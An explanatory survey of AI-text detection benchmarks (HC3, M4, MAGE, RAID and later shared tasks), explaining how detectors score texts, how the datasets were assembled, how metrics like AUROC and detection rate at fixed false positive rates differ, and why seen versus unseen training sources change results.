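# What AI-text detection benchmarks measure: HC3, M4, MAGE, RAID and their successors compared

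## What a detection benchmark contains and how a detector is scored

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Teachers use detectors to check essays, and editors use them to check submissions. Researchers test a detector by running it on a benchmark, a public collection of texts whose origins they know, and counting its mistakes. HC3, M4, MAGE and RAID are four of the best-known benchmarks, and a detector that performs very well on one of them can be nearly useless on another.

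Most of this work treats detection as a yes-or-no question, although the boundary between human and machine text is less clear. *Machine Generated Text*, a survey by Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), defines machine text as anything a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a student's own essay after a chatbot had polished it.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a detector takes a text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a single score. Someone then picks a threshold, and every text that scores above it counts as machine-written. The score need not be a probability, so 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that a machine wrote the text. Some detectors give machine text low scores, so researchers flip the sign of those scores before comparing them with the rest.

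### Two kinds of detector

A trained classifier usually starts as a language model such as RoBERTa, which has already learned a good deal about language by filling in blanked-out words. Its builders add a small final layer with two outputs, "human" and "machine", and adjust the whole network on labelled texts until its outputs match the labels. The score is the probability the network assigns to "machine". *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) trained five such classifiers. On fresh texts from the collection they had trained on, the classifiers almost always gave machine texts higher scores than human texts, but all of them did worse on a different collection. Because nobody specifies which differences the network should use, it will pick up whatever separates the human and machine texts in its training data, including differences that have nothing to do with who wrote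 them.

A likelihood-based detector needs no labelled examples, because it uses an existing language model as a measuring instrument. Such a model reads a text from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity (PPL) sums up how improbable the model found the tokens that were really there. For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, its logarithm is

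$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the text's perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty per token is the same as if there were four equally likely tokens at each step.

Generators favour probable tokens, so their texts tend to have lower perplexity than human ones, but the gap depends on which model computes the perplexity. In RAID, human texts average 9.09 and machine texts 6.61 when measured with LLaMA 7B, a small open model. With the older GPT-2 XL, machine texts average higher than human texts, at 23.8 against 21.2, because GPT-2 XL assigns extremely high perplexity to the output of one generator, MPT.

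An unusual prompt can also mislead a detector that relies on perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector has only the answer, in which the combination of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" pushes the perplexity well above the average even for human text. Their detector, Binoculars, therefore divides the log-perplexity of a text by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one language model's next-token predictions are to a second, closely related model on the same text. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, and Binoculars classifies anything under 0.901 as machine-written.

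Fast-DetectGPT (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also compares a text with a baseline. At each position, it considers the other tokens a language model might have put there. Its score is the number of standard deviations by which the log-probability of the real text exceeds the average for those alternatives. Machine texts typically score around 3 and human texts near 0.

Neither approach is reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* that trained classifiers did much worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on, while detectors that need no training were very sensitive to the choice of scoring model. Companies also sell detectors that outsiders cannot access directly, so a buyer may not know which kind they are using.

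### What goes into a benchmark

Baidya and colleagues built most of one of their two test collections themselves, and their steps show what a benchmark contains. They first took human-written answers to 15,000 questions from ELI5, a collection drawn from a Reddit forum where people explain complicated things in plain language. That choice also determined the domain (forum answers) and the language (English).

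They then chose Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, as the generator and used the forum question as the prompt. They also had to choose the decoding settings, which determine how a generator picks each next token. They capped answers at 150 tokens and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.7. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them.

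Baidya and colleagues also tested detectors on texts that another model had rewritten to sound more human, first lightly and then heavily. Altered copies like these make up the adversarial part of a benchmark, and many benchmarks have none.

After matching human and machine answers by length, the researchers split the remaining texts into 22,862 for training classifiers and 5,716 for testing them. Other teams test existing detectors without training any. The last step was to choose a metric, the rule that reduces thousands of scores to one number.

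Another team could have started from recipes, used a base model that only continues text, and sampled with more randomness. Its benchmark would have been equally legitimate, and a different detector would quite possibly have scored highest.

### Six metrics on twenty invented texts

Suppose a detector gives ten human and ten machine texts the following scores.

- Human: 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.91
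- Machine: 0.49, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.77, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.94, 0.97

Suppose also that the detector comes with a threshold of 0.50. Five of the ten human texts score above it, so the false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts wrongly called machine-written, is 50%. Nine of the ten machine texts also score above it, so the detection rate, or recall or true positive rate, is 90%.

Average recall is the mean of the share of human texts and the share of machine texts that a detector labels correctly. A detector that labels 50% of human texts and 90% of machine texts correctly has an average recall of 70%.

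F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written. The detector flagged 14 texts and was right about 9 of them, a precision of 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.643 \times 0.9}{0.643 + 0.9} = 0.75.$$

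The same sum with "human" as the class to find gives 0.625. Macro-F1, the average over the two classes, is 0.69.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. For example, ten texts of each kind make 100 pairs, and if the machine text scores higher in 88 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The curve plots the detection rate against the FPR at every possible threshold. *WaveDetect* (2026) describes AUROC as both the area and the probability. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a detector usually scores human texts higher than machine texts.

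To measure the detection rate at a fixed FPR, the tester ignores the threshold that came with the detector, decides how many human texts may be wrongly flagged, and sets a new threshold to match. If one human text in ten may be flagged, the threshold can be 0.65, and the detector catches nine machine texts. If none may be flagged, the threshold has to be above the human text that scored 0.91, and the detector catches two.

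| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Average recall | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| F1 (machine class) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

For the same detector and the same texts, a seller could truthfully report a detection rate of 90% and a critic 20%. Most of the difference comes from the single human text that scored 0.91. That text puts only 8 of the 100 pairs used to compute the AUROC in the wrong order, but it lowers the detection rate from 90% to 20% when the tester allows no false accusations.

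Real detectors can also rank texts well but have a badly placed threshold, as in the first column of the table. In *MAGE* (2023), a classifier built on Longformer, a relative of RoBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.93 on kinds of writing absent from its training data. At its chosen threshold, however, it recognised only 38% of the human texts as human, and its average recall was 68%.

A better threshold does not always help, though. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had language models rewrite human texts and ran Fast-DetectGPT on the results. The AUROC was 0.874, but at an FPR of 1% the detector caught only 30.8% of the rewritten texts, because too many human texts scored as high as the rewritten ones.

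Researchers have not settled on one metric. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) compared 20 detection papers and found little consistency in the metrics reported. They object to macro-F1 because it requires choosing a threshold, and to AUROC because it ignores precision. Hans and colleagues argue that AUROC and F1 are inadequate on their own because false positives often cause the worst harm in detection and neither metric limits them. They report detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%, while Perrone and Romano use 1% and Dugan and colleagues use 5%. Results measured at such different false positive rates are not comparable, even when they are all called "accuracy".

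### An average over chosen cases

A detector's score depends on the mix of texts in the benchmark as well as on the metric. At the threshold of 0.65, the invented detector has an FPR of 10%. Suppose that nine of the human texts are forum posts and the one at 0.91 is a lab report. The detector then got every forum post right and the only lab report wrong. If the makers had collected five of each, and the other lab reports had scored like the first, the FPR at the same threshold would have been 50%. Both figures are correct, but each is an average over the texts that the makers chose to include.

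Published results for plain likelihood, the simplest likelihood-based score, vary just as much. Bao and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.87 for it on texts from five older generators. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) reports between 0.43 and 0.49, no better than guessing, on the three tasks of a benchmark called MIRAGE, which cover generated, polished and rewritten text. The scoring also differed. Bao and colleagues let each generator score its own output, which few real users can do, whereas the MIRAGE tests used one small stand-in model for all texts.

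A benchmark score is an average over the texts its makers chose, so its meaning depends on which generators, generator settings, prompts, kinds of writing, languages and altered copies they included, and on how they gathered the human texts.

Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported for NPR on editors who screen submissions with imperfect detectors and on writers who say they were falsely accused. A seller may claim that its detector has an FPR of 5%, but that rate was measured on a particular collection of human texts, and it applies to an accused writer's text only to the extent that the collection included similar writing. The probability that an accusation is wrong is different from the FPR, because it also depends on how many of the submissions were machine-generated. After testing twelve detectors, Dugan and colleagues opposed using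 them "in any sort of disciplinary or punitive context". They add that an accusation can do significant harm even when the detector is right.

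## How HC3, M4, MAGE and RAID were assembled

Researchers were collecting machine-written text to test detectors before ChatGPT existed. TuringBench (2021) offered about 200,000 texts, and RuATD, a 2022 competition, provided a similar collection in Russian. Many of RuATD's generators were models tuned for a single job, such as translating or summarising. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and HC3, M4, MAGE and RAID all date from the next two years.

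HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, came first, in January 2023. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected answers from people and from ChatGPT to the same questions to learn how the two differ; detection was only one of their aims. They also asked 17 volunteers to judge the answers. In the English tests, frequent users of ChatGPT who saw a pair of answers picked out ChatGPT's 90% of the time. People who had never heard of ChatGPT, and who saw one answer at a time, recognised only 48% of its answers. The frequent users also rated ChatGPT's answer more helpful for 57% of the questions. All the machine-written text in HC3 comes from ChatGPT, which was enough for a study of one chatbot.

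Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, objected that earlier collections covered only one or two languages, a single generator or a single domain. They built *M4* to vary all three at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), at Westlake University, the University of Hong Kong and Tencent, made a similar complaint in *Deepfake Text Detection in the Wild*, whose dataset is now called MAGE. They give the example of a fake BBC article that could come from any of dozens of models, which a detector must classify without information about which model wrote it.

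Dugan and colleagues, at four universities in the United States and Britain, released RAID in 2024. They were concerned mainly with how people used the existing collections. Developers were advertising accuracies of 99% or more, often measured on texts they had generated themselves, and outsiders could not compare the claims. RAID is meant to give every detector the same test under the same conditions.

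### Where the human texts came from

All four teams took their human texts mainly from public datasets, most of which other researchers had made for different purposes, such as training systems to answer questions or summarise news. None of the teams commissioned new writing. Guo and colleagues considered asking experts to write questions and answers for HC3, but decided this would be tedious and too expensive.

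HC3 has 58,546 human answers in English, and 51,336 of them (88%) come from ELI5, the collection of Reddit explanations that Baidya and colleagues also used. The rest cover investment, medicine, general knowledge and computer science. Most of the English answers are therefore by Reddit users, so "human experts" is a generous description. For the computer science part, the team copied 842 descriptions of concepts from Wikipedia and wrote a question for each, so these texts were not originally written as answers. The 22,259 human answers in Chinese come from seven sources, which add law and psychology, and no source makes up as large a share of them as ELI5 does of the English answers.

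M4 draws on eleven sources. Wang and colleagues took 3,000 texts from each of ten, plus 5,798 peer reviews of conference papers, which makes 35,798 human texts. The English sources are Wikipedia, the how-to site WikiHow, ELI5, abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, and the peer reviews. Each of the other six languages has one source:

- Arabic: Wikipedia
- Bulgarian: a mixture of real and fake news
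- Chinese: answers to questions from the web
- Indonesian: news
- Russian: RuATD's human texts, which include government documents and twentieth-century diaries
- Urdu: news

The team replaced RuATD's machine texts with new ones it generated. It also gathered more than 10 million additional human texts with no machine counterparts.

MAGE starts from ten datasets: Reddit debates, Yelp reviews, two sets of news, ELI5, two sets of stories, everyday scenarios from a test of common sense, Wikipedia paragraphs, and scientific writing. Li and colleagues first sampled up to 1,000 human texts from each, or 9,581 in all. Machine texts from their 27 generators then far outnumbered these, so the team added more human texts from the same datasets. The Yelp part grew from 1,000 human texts to 37,706. The counts in the paper's appendix add up to 154,078 human texts, of which at most 6% have a machine counterpart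 on the same subject, whereas nearly every human text in HC3 and RAID has one.

Dugan and colleagues used 14,971 human texts, the fewest of the four teams. They took about 2,000 from each of eight domains, except for film reviews, where the source had only 1,143. The other domains are paper abstracts, book summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts and Wikipedia introductions. They preferred domains where people might misuse generators and where generators were likely to make mistakes, because mistakes can help identify machine text. They describe the news articles as coming from the BBC and prompted the generators for BBC articles, but the download page for the RAID software lists articles from the *New York Times*.

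Older texts labelled "human" were almost certainly written by people, but a generator may have been trained on them and could reproduce parts of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk for MAGE. Dugan and colleagues avoided it only for paper abstracts, by keeping just those from 2023 or later. Researchers could have used ChatGPT to write those abstracts, so their "human" label is a little less certain than that of a film review from 2011.

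The benchmarks also share sources, so testing a detector on a second benchmark does not guarantee that the human texts are new to it, even when the machine texts are. HC3, M4 and MAGE all include answers from ELI5, and all four benchmarks contain text from Wikipedia. A classifier trained on HC3 may therefore have already seen some of the human answers in the Reddit part of M4.

### How the teams made the machine texts

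When Guo and colleagues began building HC3, ChatGPT was available only through a preview website. They entered the questions into its input box, with some help from web automation software, and had no control over decoding settings. They started a new thread for every question because ChatGPT's answers depend on earlier messages in a conversation. They usually kept one answer per question, since repeated answers differed little, but the English general-knowledge part has three per question. They collected 26,903 ChatGPT answers in English and 17,522 in Chinese.

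The later teams could automate text generation because they used programming interfaces or ran open models on their own hardware. M4's six generators are ChatGPT, GPT-4, davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model), Cohere, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz. Wang and colleagues gave them the title of an article or paper, or a question from a forum, and asked for a matching text. The dataset has 147,895 texts, of which 112,097 are machine-generated. The project was cheap by the field's standards. The team spent $600 on calls to ChatGPT and davinci-003, and used about 2,500 hours of processor time on Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz.

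MAGE mostly relies on continuation, in which a model receives the first 30 words of a human text and writes the rest. Where the source dataset supplied a topic or headline, Li and colleagues also used it to prompt the three OpenAI models in two other ways. One human news article could therefore lead to 33 machine texts, one from each of the 27 models and six more from the OpenAI models. After removing texts that were too long or too short, they had 294,381 machine texts.

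To build RAID, Dugan and colleagues gave eleven generators only the title of each human text. They ran each generator with two decoding methods, always picking the most probable token or sampling at random, and used each method with and without a penalty for repetition. The companies with closed models did not offer the same penalty, so those models have two settings instead of four. Generation took 15 days on 32 graphics processors in November 2023 and produced 509,014 machine texts. The team then altered the texts in eleven ways, for example by adding misspellings, deleting articles or paraphrasing.

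RAID is close to a complete grid, in which every generator produces text for every title under every setting it supports. If a detector does worse when the repetition penalty is on, the penalty is the likely cause, because the titles and generators are the same. M4 has gaps that make such conclusions harder. In its final version, all the machine-written Urdu texts are news articles that ChatGPT generated at a temperature of 0. A detector's low score on them could be due to the language, the domain, the generator or the setting, and researchers can't tell which because M4 has no other machine-written Urdu texts for comparison.

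### What the teams released

All four teams published their texts. Guo and colleagues also released the classifiers they had trained on HC3, and Dugan and colleagues later included one of these among the twelve detectors they tested on RAID. Wang and colleagues warned that M4 is probably not enough to serve as a standard benchmark and recommended it as a growing repository instead. Many of the same people later built *M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) and ran *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025), a competition with an English and a multilingual track.

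The MAGE download from Li, Li and colleagues has separate sets for training, tuning and testing a classifier, plus two harder test sets. One contains GPT-4 texts based on four datasets that the main collection does not use, and the other adds paraphrased texts.

Of the four benchmarks, only RAID was released with a permanent public contest. Dugan and colleagues published 10% of the texts without labels, so developers cannot check the answers themselves. They submit their detectors' scores for these texts, and a leaderboard shows the results. It lists detectors trained on RAID separately from the others, but relies on developers to say which list they belong on. The team expects developers to tune their detectors to RAID even without training on its texts, and hopes that the hidden labels and regular new versions will limit the harm.

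The table compares the four benchmarks as their papers describe them. Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly.

| | HC3 | M4 | MAGE | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Human texts | 80,805 | 35,798 | 154,078 | 14,971 |
| Machine texts | 44,425 | 112,097 | 294,381 | 509,014 before alteration |
| Generators | 1 | 6 | 27, from 7 families | 11 |
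| Domains | 5 sources in English, 7 in Chinese | 5 in English, 1 source in each other language | 10 source datasets | 8 |
| Languages | English, Chinese | 7 | English | English |
| Altered copies | None | None | Paraphrases, in one test set | 11 kinds, for a total of 6,287,820 texts |
| Main metric | F1 | Accuracy, with F1 | Average recall, with AUROC | Detection rate at 5% FPR |
| Did the makers train detectors on it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

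### RAID's comparison of thirteen datasets

Dugan and colleagues made a comparison of their own when they introduced RAID. It covers thirteen datasets, including RAID, and gives the size of each, with a tick or a cross for whether it covers a range of domains, models, decoding settings ("sampling"), languages and adversarial changes. RAID has four ticks out of five, more than any other dataset. These are the rows for the four benchmarks:

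| | Size | Domains | Models | Sampling | Multilingual | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 26.9k | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| M4 | 122k | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| MAGE | 447k | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RAID | 6.2M | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

HC3 and M4 both have a tick for multiple languages, although HC3 has two and M4 has seven. Of the two, only M4 offers some evidence of how a detector handles Arabic or Urdu. CCD, another dataset with this tick, contains program code, so "multilingual" presumably refers to programming languages in its case.

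RAID's own cross in this column is out of date. The RAID download now includes an extra set of German and Czech news and Python code. RAID should therefore have a tick by the standard applied to HC3, although its main training and test sets are still in English.

The sizes are even harder to compare, because the table does not count the same thing in every row. The 26.9k for HC3 matches the number of ChatGPT's answers in English. It leaves out all the human answers and everything in Chinese, even though the same row marks HC3 as multilingual. The 122k for M4 includes human texts and every language. Counted that way, HC3 has 125,230 texts, slightly more than M4, although the table makes it look less than a quarter of M4's size. If the table had also counted the 10 million unpaired human texts that Wang and colleagues gathered, M4 would have been the largest of the thirteen.

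M4's total also depends on the version of the paper. The first version reported 122,481 texts, and the final one reports 147,895. Wang and colleagues added Bulgarian and GPT-4, while LLaMA and FLAN-T5, two generators in the first version, are missing from the final list. Two researchers who report results "on M4" may therefore have tested their detectors on different generators.

The number for MAGE needs a smaller correction. Dugan and colleagues describe it as 447,000 generations, but about a third of the texts are human. Li and colleagues, who made MAGE, report 447,674 texts, but the counts in their appendix add up to 448,459. RAID has grown since its row was written, and Dugan and colleagues now put the release at over 10 million documents, with eleven genres and twelve kinds of alteration.

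Some of the other ticks are just as coarse. HC3 has one for domains, although a single Reddit collection supplies 88% of its English human answers and 62% of its English ChatGPT answers. M4, MAGE and RAID all have one for models, with 6, 27 and 11 generators respectively. MAGE's lead over RAID is much smaller when counted by model family, with seven families to RAID's five. Nine of MAGE's generators are versions of OPT, and five are sizes of FLAN-T5. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues deliberately took only the largest model from each family, plus an official chat version where one was available.

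A cross can also mislead. MAGE has one for adversarial changes, which fits the first version of the paper, with its six test settings and no altered texts. The final version has eight settings, including one with paraphrases. M4 has a cross for sampling, although its decoding settings vary. For example, BLOOMz generated its arXiv abstracts with a mild repetition penalty, while most of the other generators ran on their default settings. This cross is still fair, because M4 does not contain the same BLOOMz abstracts without the penalty and so cannot be used to measure the penalty's effect.

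The table is also right in its central claim. Only RAID, of the thirteen datasets, varies decoding settings systematically, and it combines this with a range of domains, recent models (for 2024) and altered texts. The ticks are a reasonable guide to what a dataset leaves out entirely but a poor one to how much of something it contains, so anyone choosing between M4 and HC3 for a multilingual test would have to look up the languages, the generators in each language and the version.

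## Whether the detector was trained on the same kind of text

A benchmark result also depends on the texts the detector was trained on, so two researchers using the same version of a benchmark can still measure different things. A domain or generator is "seen" if the training texts include examples from it and "unseen" otherwise. In both cases, the test texts were not used in training.

If a classifier is trained on recipes by people and by ChatGPT, recipes are a seen domain and ChatGPT is a seen generator. A poem by Mistral would be unseen in both respects. Doing well on new recipes from people and ChatGPT shows that the classifier has learned to distinguish those two sources of recipes, but it is little evidence that the classifier could recognize the poem as machine-written.

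### MAGE's eight settings

*MAGE* tests detectors in eight settings intended to be increasingly difficult. In the first four, the training and test texts come from the same sources. The fifth setting leaves one family of generators out of the training texts and tests the classifier on that family, repeating this for each of the seven families. The sixth does the same with each of the ten domains.

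The seventh and eighth settings use MAGE's two harder test sets, one of GPT-4 texts and one of paraphrases. The GPT-4 texts are news, dialogues, scientific answers and film reviews. An OpenAI model paraphrased these and the matching human texts sentence by sentence, and MAGE counts every paraphrase as machine-written, even if a person wrote the original.

These are the results for Longformer, the best of the four detectors they tried.

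| Setting | Training texts | Test texts | Average recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One domain, one generator | Same sources | 96.6% | 0.99 |
| 2 | All domains, one generator family | Same sources | 96.1% | 0.99 |
| 3 | One domain, all families | Same sources | 93.5% | 0.99 |
| 4 | All domains, all families | Same sources | 90.5% | 0.99 |
| 5 | All domains, six families | The seventh family | 86.6% | 0.95 |
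| 6 | Nine domains, all families | The tenth domain | 68.4% | 0.93 |
| 7 | The main collection | Four new datasets, GPT-4 | 75.8% | 0.94 |
| 8 | The main collection | As in 7, plus paraphrases | 66.9% | 0.75 |

Variety makes the task harder even when every source is familiar. Longformer's average recall fell six points between the first setting and the fourth. GLTR, which uses how highly a language model ranks each token, fell from 87.5% to 55.4%, barely better than guessing. To explain this, the researchers compared how often human and machine texts used various parts of speech, sentence structures and kinds of names. Within one domain and one generator, the differences were clear, and a detector could rely on something as simple as the number of dates. The differences shrank as the researchers pooled more sources.

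The settings are only loosely ordered by difficulty. Longformer did better in the seventh than in the sixth, although the seventh combines new domains with a new generator. The two settings use different test texts, and the classifier in the seventh was trained on all ten domains instead of nine, so their scores are not directly comparable. An "unseen domain" can also resemble the training texts, because MAGE treats each source dataset as a domain. When the researchers left out one set of news articles, the other set stayed in the training texts.

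Most of the figures are averages over several classifiers. The sixth setting, for example, used ten, each trained with a different domain left out. Such an average is a fair estimate of how well this way of building a detector handles a new domain, but it is not the score of any single detector.

The split makes no difference to a detector that needs no training. DetectGPT, an earlier likelihood-based detector, had an average recall of 60.5% in both the fourth and sixth settings.

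Researchers still use MAGE's settings, though not always in the same way. Like MAGE, *MD-ProTector* (2026) describes training a separate detector for each omitted domain or model family. But it reports using only one model from each unseen family, such as the smallest of the nine OPT models, so its results are not directly comparable with MAGE's.

### Training on one source, or on none

For M4, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on each source, tested it on all of them, and arranged the results in a grid. With five sources, a grid has 25 cells. The five on the diagonal show how well a detector does on the source it was trained on, and the other 20 show how well it does on the others. A grid shows which sources resemble each other, which MAGE's averages hide. But it probably understates what a developer could achieve, since a developer with five sources would train on more than one.

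Dugan and colleagues trained no detectors when they introduced RAID. They ran existing detectors with their default settings, as an ordinary user would, to test how they would cope with unfamiliar text. This is the most relevant test for someone about to buy a detector, but the same text can come from a source that is in one detector's training data and not in another's.

OpenAI's RoBERTa detector was trained only on GPT-2's output. It caught 99.6% of RAID's news articles by GPT-2 but only 41.5% of those by GPT-4. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught every news article by GPT-4 but only 19% of those by Mistral. Its makers do not disclose their training data, but Dugan and colleagues argue that outsiders can infer some of it from patterns like this one. An off-the-shelf detector's average score on RAID therefore combines results on sources that were in its training data and sources that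 were not, often in unknown proportions.

### The 2025 shared task on RAID

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same data. The organisers deliberately included no unseen sources in the test because they wanted to find out whether one detector could learn a large but fixed set of sources. Earlier competitions had either kept to a single domain or held back some domains and generators for the test.

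The organisers gave the teams labelled texts from all eight of RAID's main domains and all eleven generators, then tested the detectors on other texts from the same domains and generators. The test set had 1,600 human texts, 200 from each domain, and the 54,400 unaltered machine texts based on them. Each machine text was in the same set, training or test, as the human text it was based on, so a detector tested on one generator's recipe for a dish had not been trained on another generator's recipe for it. Because RAID has so few human texts compared with machine ones, the organisers also supplied links to the original sources of the human texts, and many teams collected more.

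Nine teams submitted 23 detectors over three months. Leidos fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa. Pangram, which sells a detector, started with one it had trained on a wide range of other data. It found the machine texts in RAID's training set that this detector got most badly wrong, added them and their human counterparts to its own data, and trained again. The organisers ran Binoculars and three other existing detectors for comparison.

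The table gives some of the detection rates on unaltered texts at a false positive rate of 5%. Leidos and Pangram also had the highest detection rate on altered texts, at 97.7% each.

| Detector | Training on RAID | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leidos, best entry | Yes | 99.4% |
| Pangram | Yes, after other data | 99.3% |
| USTC-BUPT, RoBERTa-large | Yes | 98.1% |
| LuxVeri, best entry | Yes, on about 10% of the data | 82.6% |
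| Binoculars | No | 79.0% |
| MOSAIC, best entry | No | 75.2% |
| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS, best entry | No | 57.1% |
| USTC-BUPT, RoBERTa-base | Yes, on a subset | 30.8% |

The top results show that a single, fairly small model can learn to recognise text from eleven generators in eight domains under several decoding settings. MAGE's fourth setting had suggested this too, but its classifier wrongly flagged 17% of the human texts. The best Leidos entry performed consistently across domains, catching at least 98.3% of the machine texts in each.

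The organisers chose a separate threshold for each detector in each domain, so that about 10 of the 200 human texts were wrongly classified as machine-written. The 99.4% is a rate at those thresholds, not an accuracy. To reproduce it, a user would need to know a text's domain and have enough human texts from that domain to set the threshold.

Training on the same sources as the test texts did not guarantee good results. *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Mobin and Islam, 2025) describes the system that reached 82.6%, which combined two RoBERTa models. Because of limited computing power, it was trained on only about a tenth of the public data, though that sample covered every domain and generator. It caught 54.6% of the texts by Cohere's base model, while Binoculars, which was not trained on any of them, caught 93.5%. The weaker USTC-BUPT entry caught 98.8% of the machine-written recipes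 but only 3.1% of the film reviews.

The 20-point gap between Leidos and Binoculars reflects training data as well as method, because the Leidos detector was trained on output from RAID's generators. It would lose that advantage on a new generator, while Binoculars would be in much the same position as it was on RAID. The competition didn't test how large the advantage was. MAGE did leave sources out of training, and Longformer lost four points there on a new generator family and 22 on a new domain.

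Dugan and colleagues caution in their conclusion that good results in such a constrained setting do not imply that a detector will generalise to unseen models. They still think the setting is realistic, because a company that sells detection can expect most texts to come from a few popular models (they name Gemini Pro, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o) and a few high-risk domains, such as essays and news. It therefore makes sense, in their view, to concentrate on those.

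None of those three is in RAID, so even the winners would have needed new training texts to follow this advice. The argument supports a detector whose makers keep retraining it as popular models change, but it supports much less strongly one that someone downloads once and uses for years. The organisers also say it is unclear whether their results would hold with more varied prompts and paraphrasing tools.

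The organisers give two other reasons for caution. First, RAID contains formatting differences that make detection easier, and the organisers had not established how much these contributed. Second, they had given the teams links to the public datasets that the human test texts come from, so a team could have trained on some of these texts by accident. Its detector would then give them unusually low scores, which would lower the threshold for a 5% FPR and raise the detection rate. The organisers consider this unlikely because the datasets are so large.

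### Competitions that held sources back

*SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with the opposite design. In its English track, teams trained their detectors on M4's five English domains and four of its generators. They did not know that the test would consist of student essays, a domain missing from the training data, or that GPT-4 would be among the generators. Only 15 of the 125 teams beat the organisers' baseline accuracy of 88.5%. The winner, Genaios, reached 96.9% by combining the two main approaches. It measured how predictable each token was to four LLaMA 2 models and trained a classifier on these measurements.

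This score is lower than the 99.4% on RAID, but it is better evidence of how a detector handles new text. It is mainly evidence about a new domain, because GPT-4, the only generator new to the teams, wrote just 3,000 of the 18,000 machine essays. Another 12,000 came from the four generators in the training data, and 3,000 came from BLOOMz, which was in the development data.

Many of the weaker detectors mislabeled unfamiliar human writing as machine-written, as Longformer did on MAGE's unseen domains. The 84th-place team's detector caught every machine-written essay, but its precision of 64% means it also flagged about 63% of the human-written ones.

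*GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, held at the same 2025 workshop as the RAID competition, shows the effect of the split most directly. Wang and colleagues merged HC3, M4GT-Bench and MAGE and allowed the teams to train on nothing else. The organisers fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on the 610,767 English training texts and tested it three times:

- On other texts from the same three collections, its accuracy was 96.2%.
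- On human texts from RAID and machine texts from another collection, it was 83.1%.
- On the final test set, which came from other sources again, it was 74.9%.

The classifier was the same each time, so the 21-point fall comes entirely from the test texts. Part of it comes from new sources, and part from texts in the second and third sets that someone had polished or altered to look more human. The first figure may also be slightly too high, because the organisers split the merged collections at random. A ChatGPT answer could therefore be in the training set and the human answer to the same question in the development set.

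The winning team, Advacheck, had an overall accuracy of 83.1%. It scored 97.2% on peer reviews, which also appear in the training data, and 48.0% on MixSet, a small collection with unfamiliar domains and many altered texts.

The results show that "seen" is a matter of degree. The organisers count essays from IELTS, an English-language exam, as a seen domain because the training data include student essays. But native speakers wrote the training essays, while English is a second language for the IELTS candidates. The RoBERTa classifier reached 92.2% on the peer reviews but only 63.4% on the IELTS essays.

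### RAID's leaderboard and the risk of overfitting

The RAID leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately from the others. Without this separation, readers could mistake the score of a detector trained on text from all eleven generators for evidence that it can detect text from new ones. However, developers choose which list their detector appears on, and those who sell detectors have some reason to prefer the list for detectors not trained on RAID.

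Dugan and colleagues score entries automatically and let a developer submit several detectors at once. The hidden labels prevent developers from training on the answers, but developers can still see from the published results which of their versions works best on this test set. SemEval's organisers guarded against this more strictly by giving no feedback during the test phase, and those of GenAI Task 1 by limiting the number of attempts. A developer determined to cheat could also work out the hidden labels by searching the public source datasets for the human texts and labelling the rest as machine-written.

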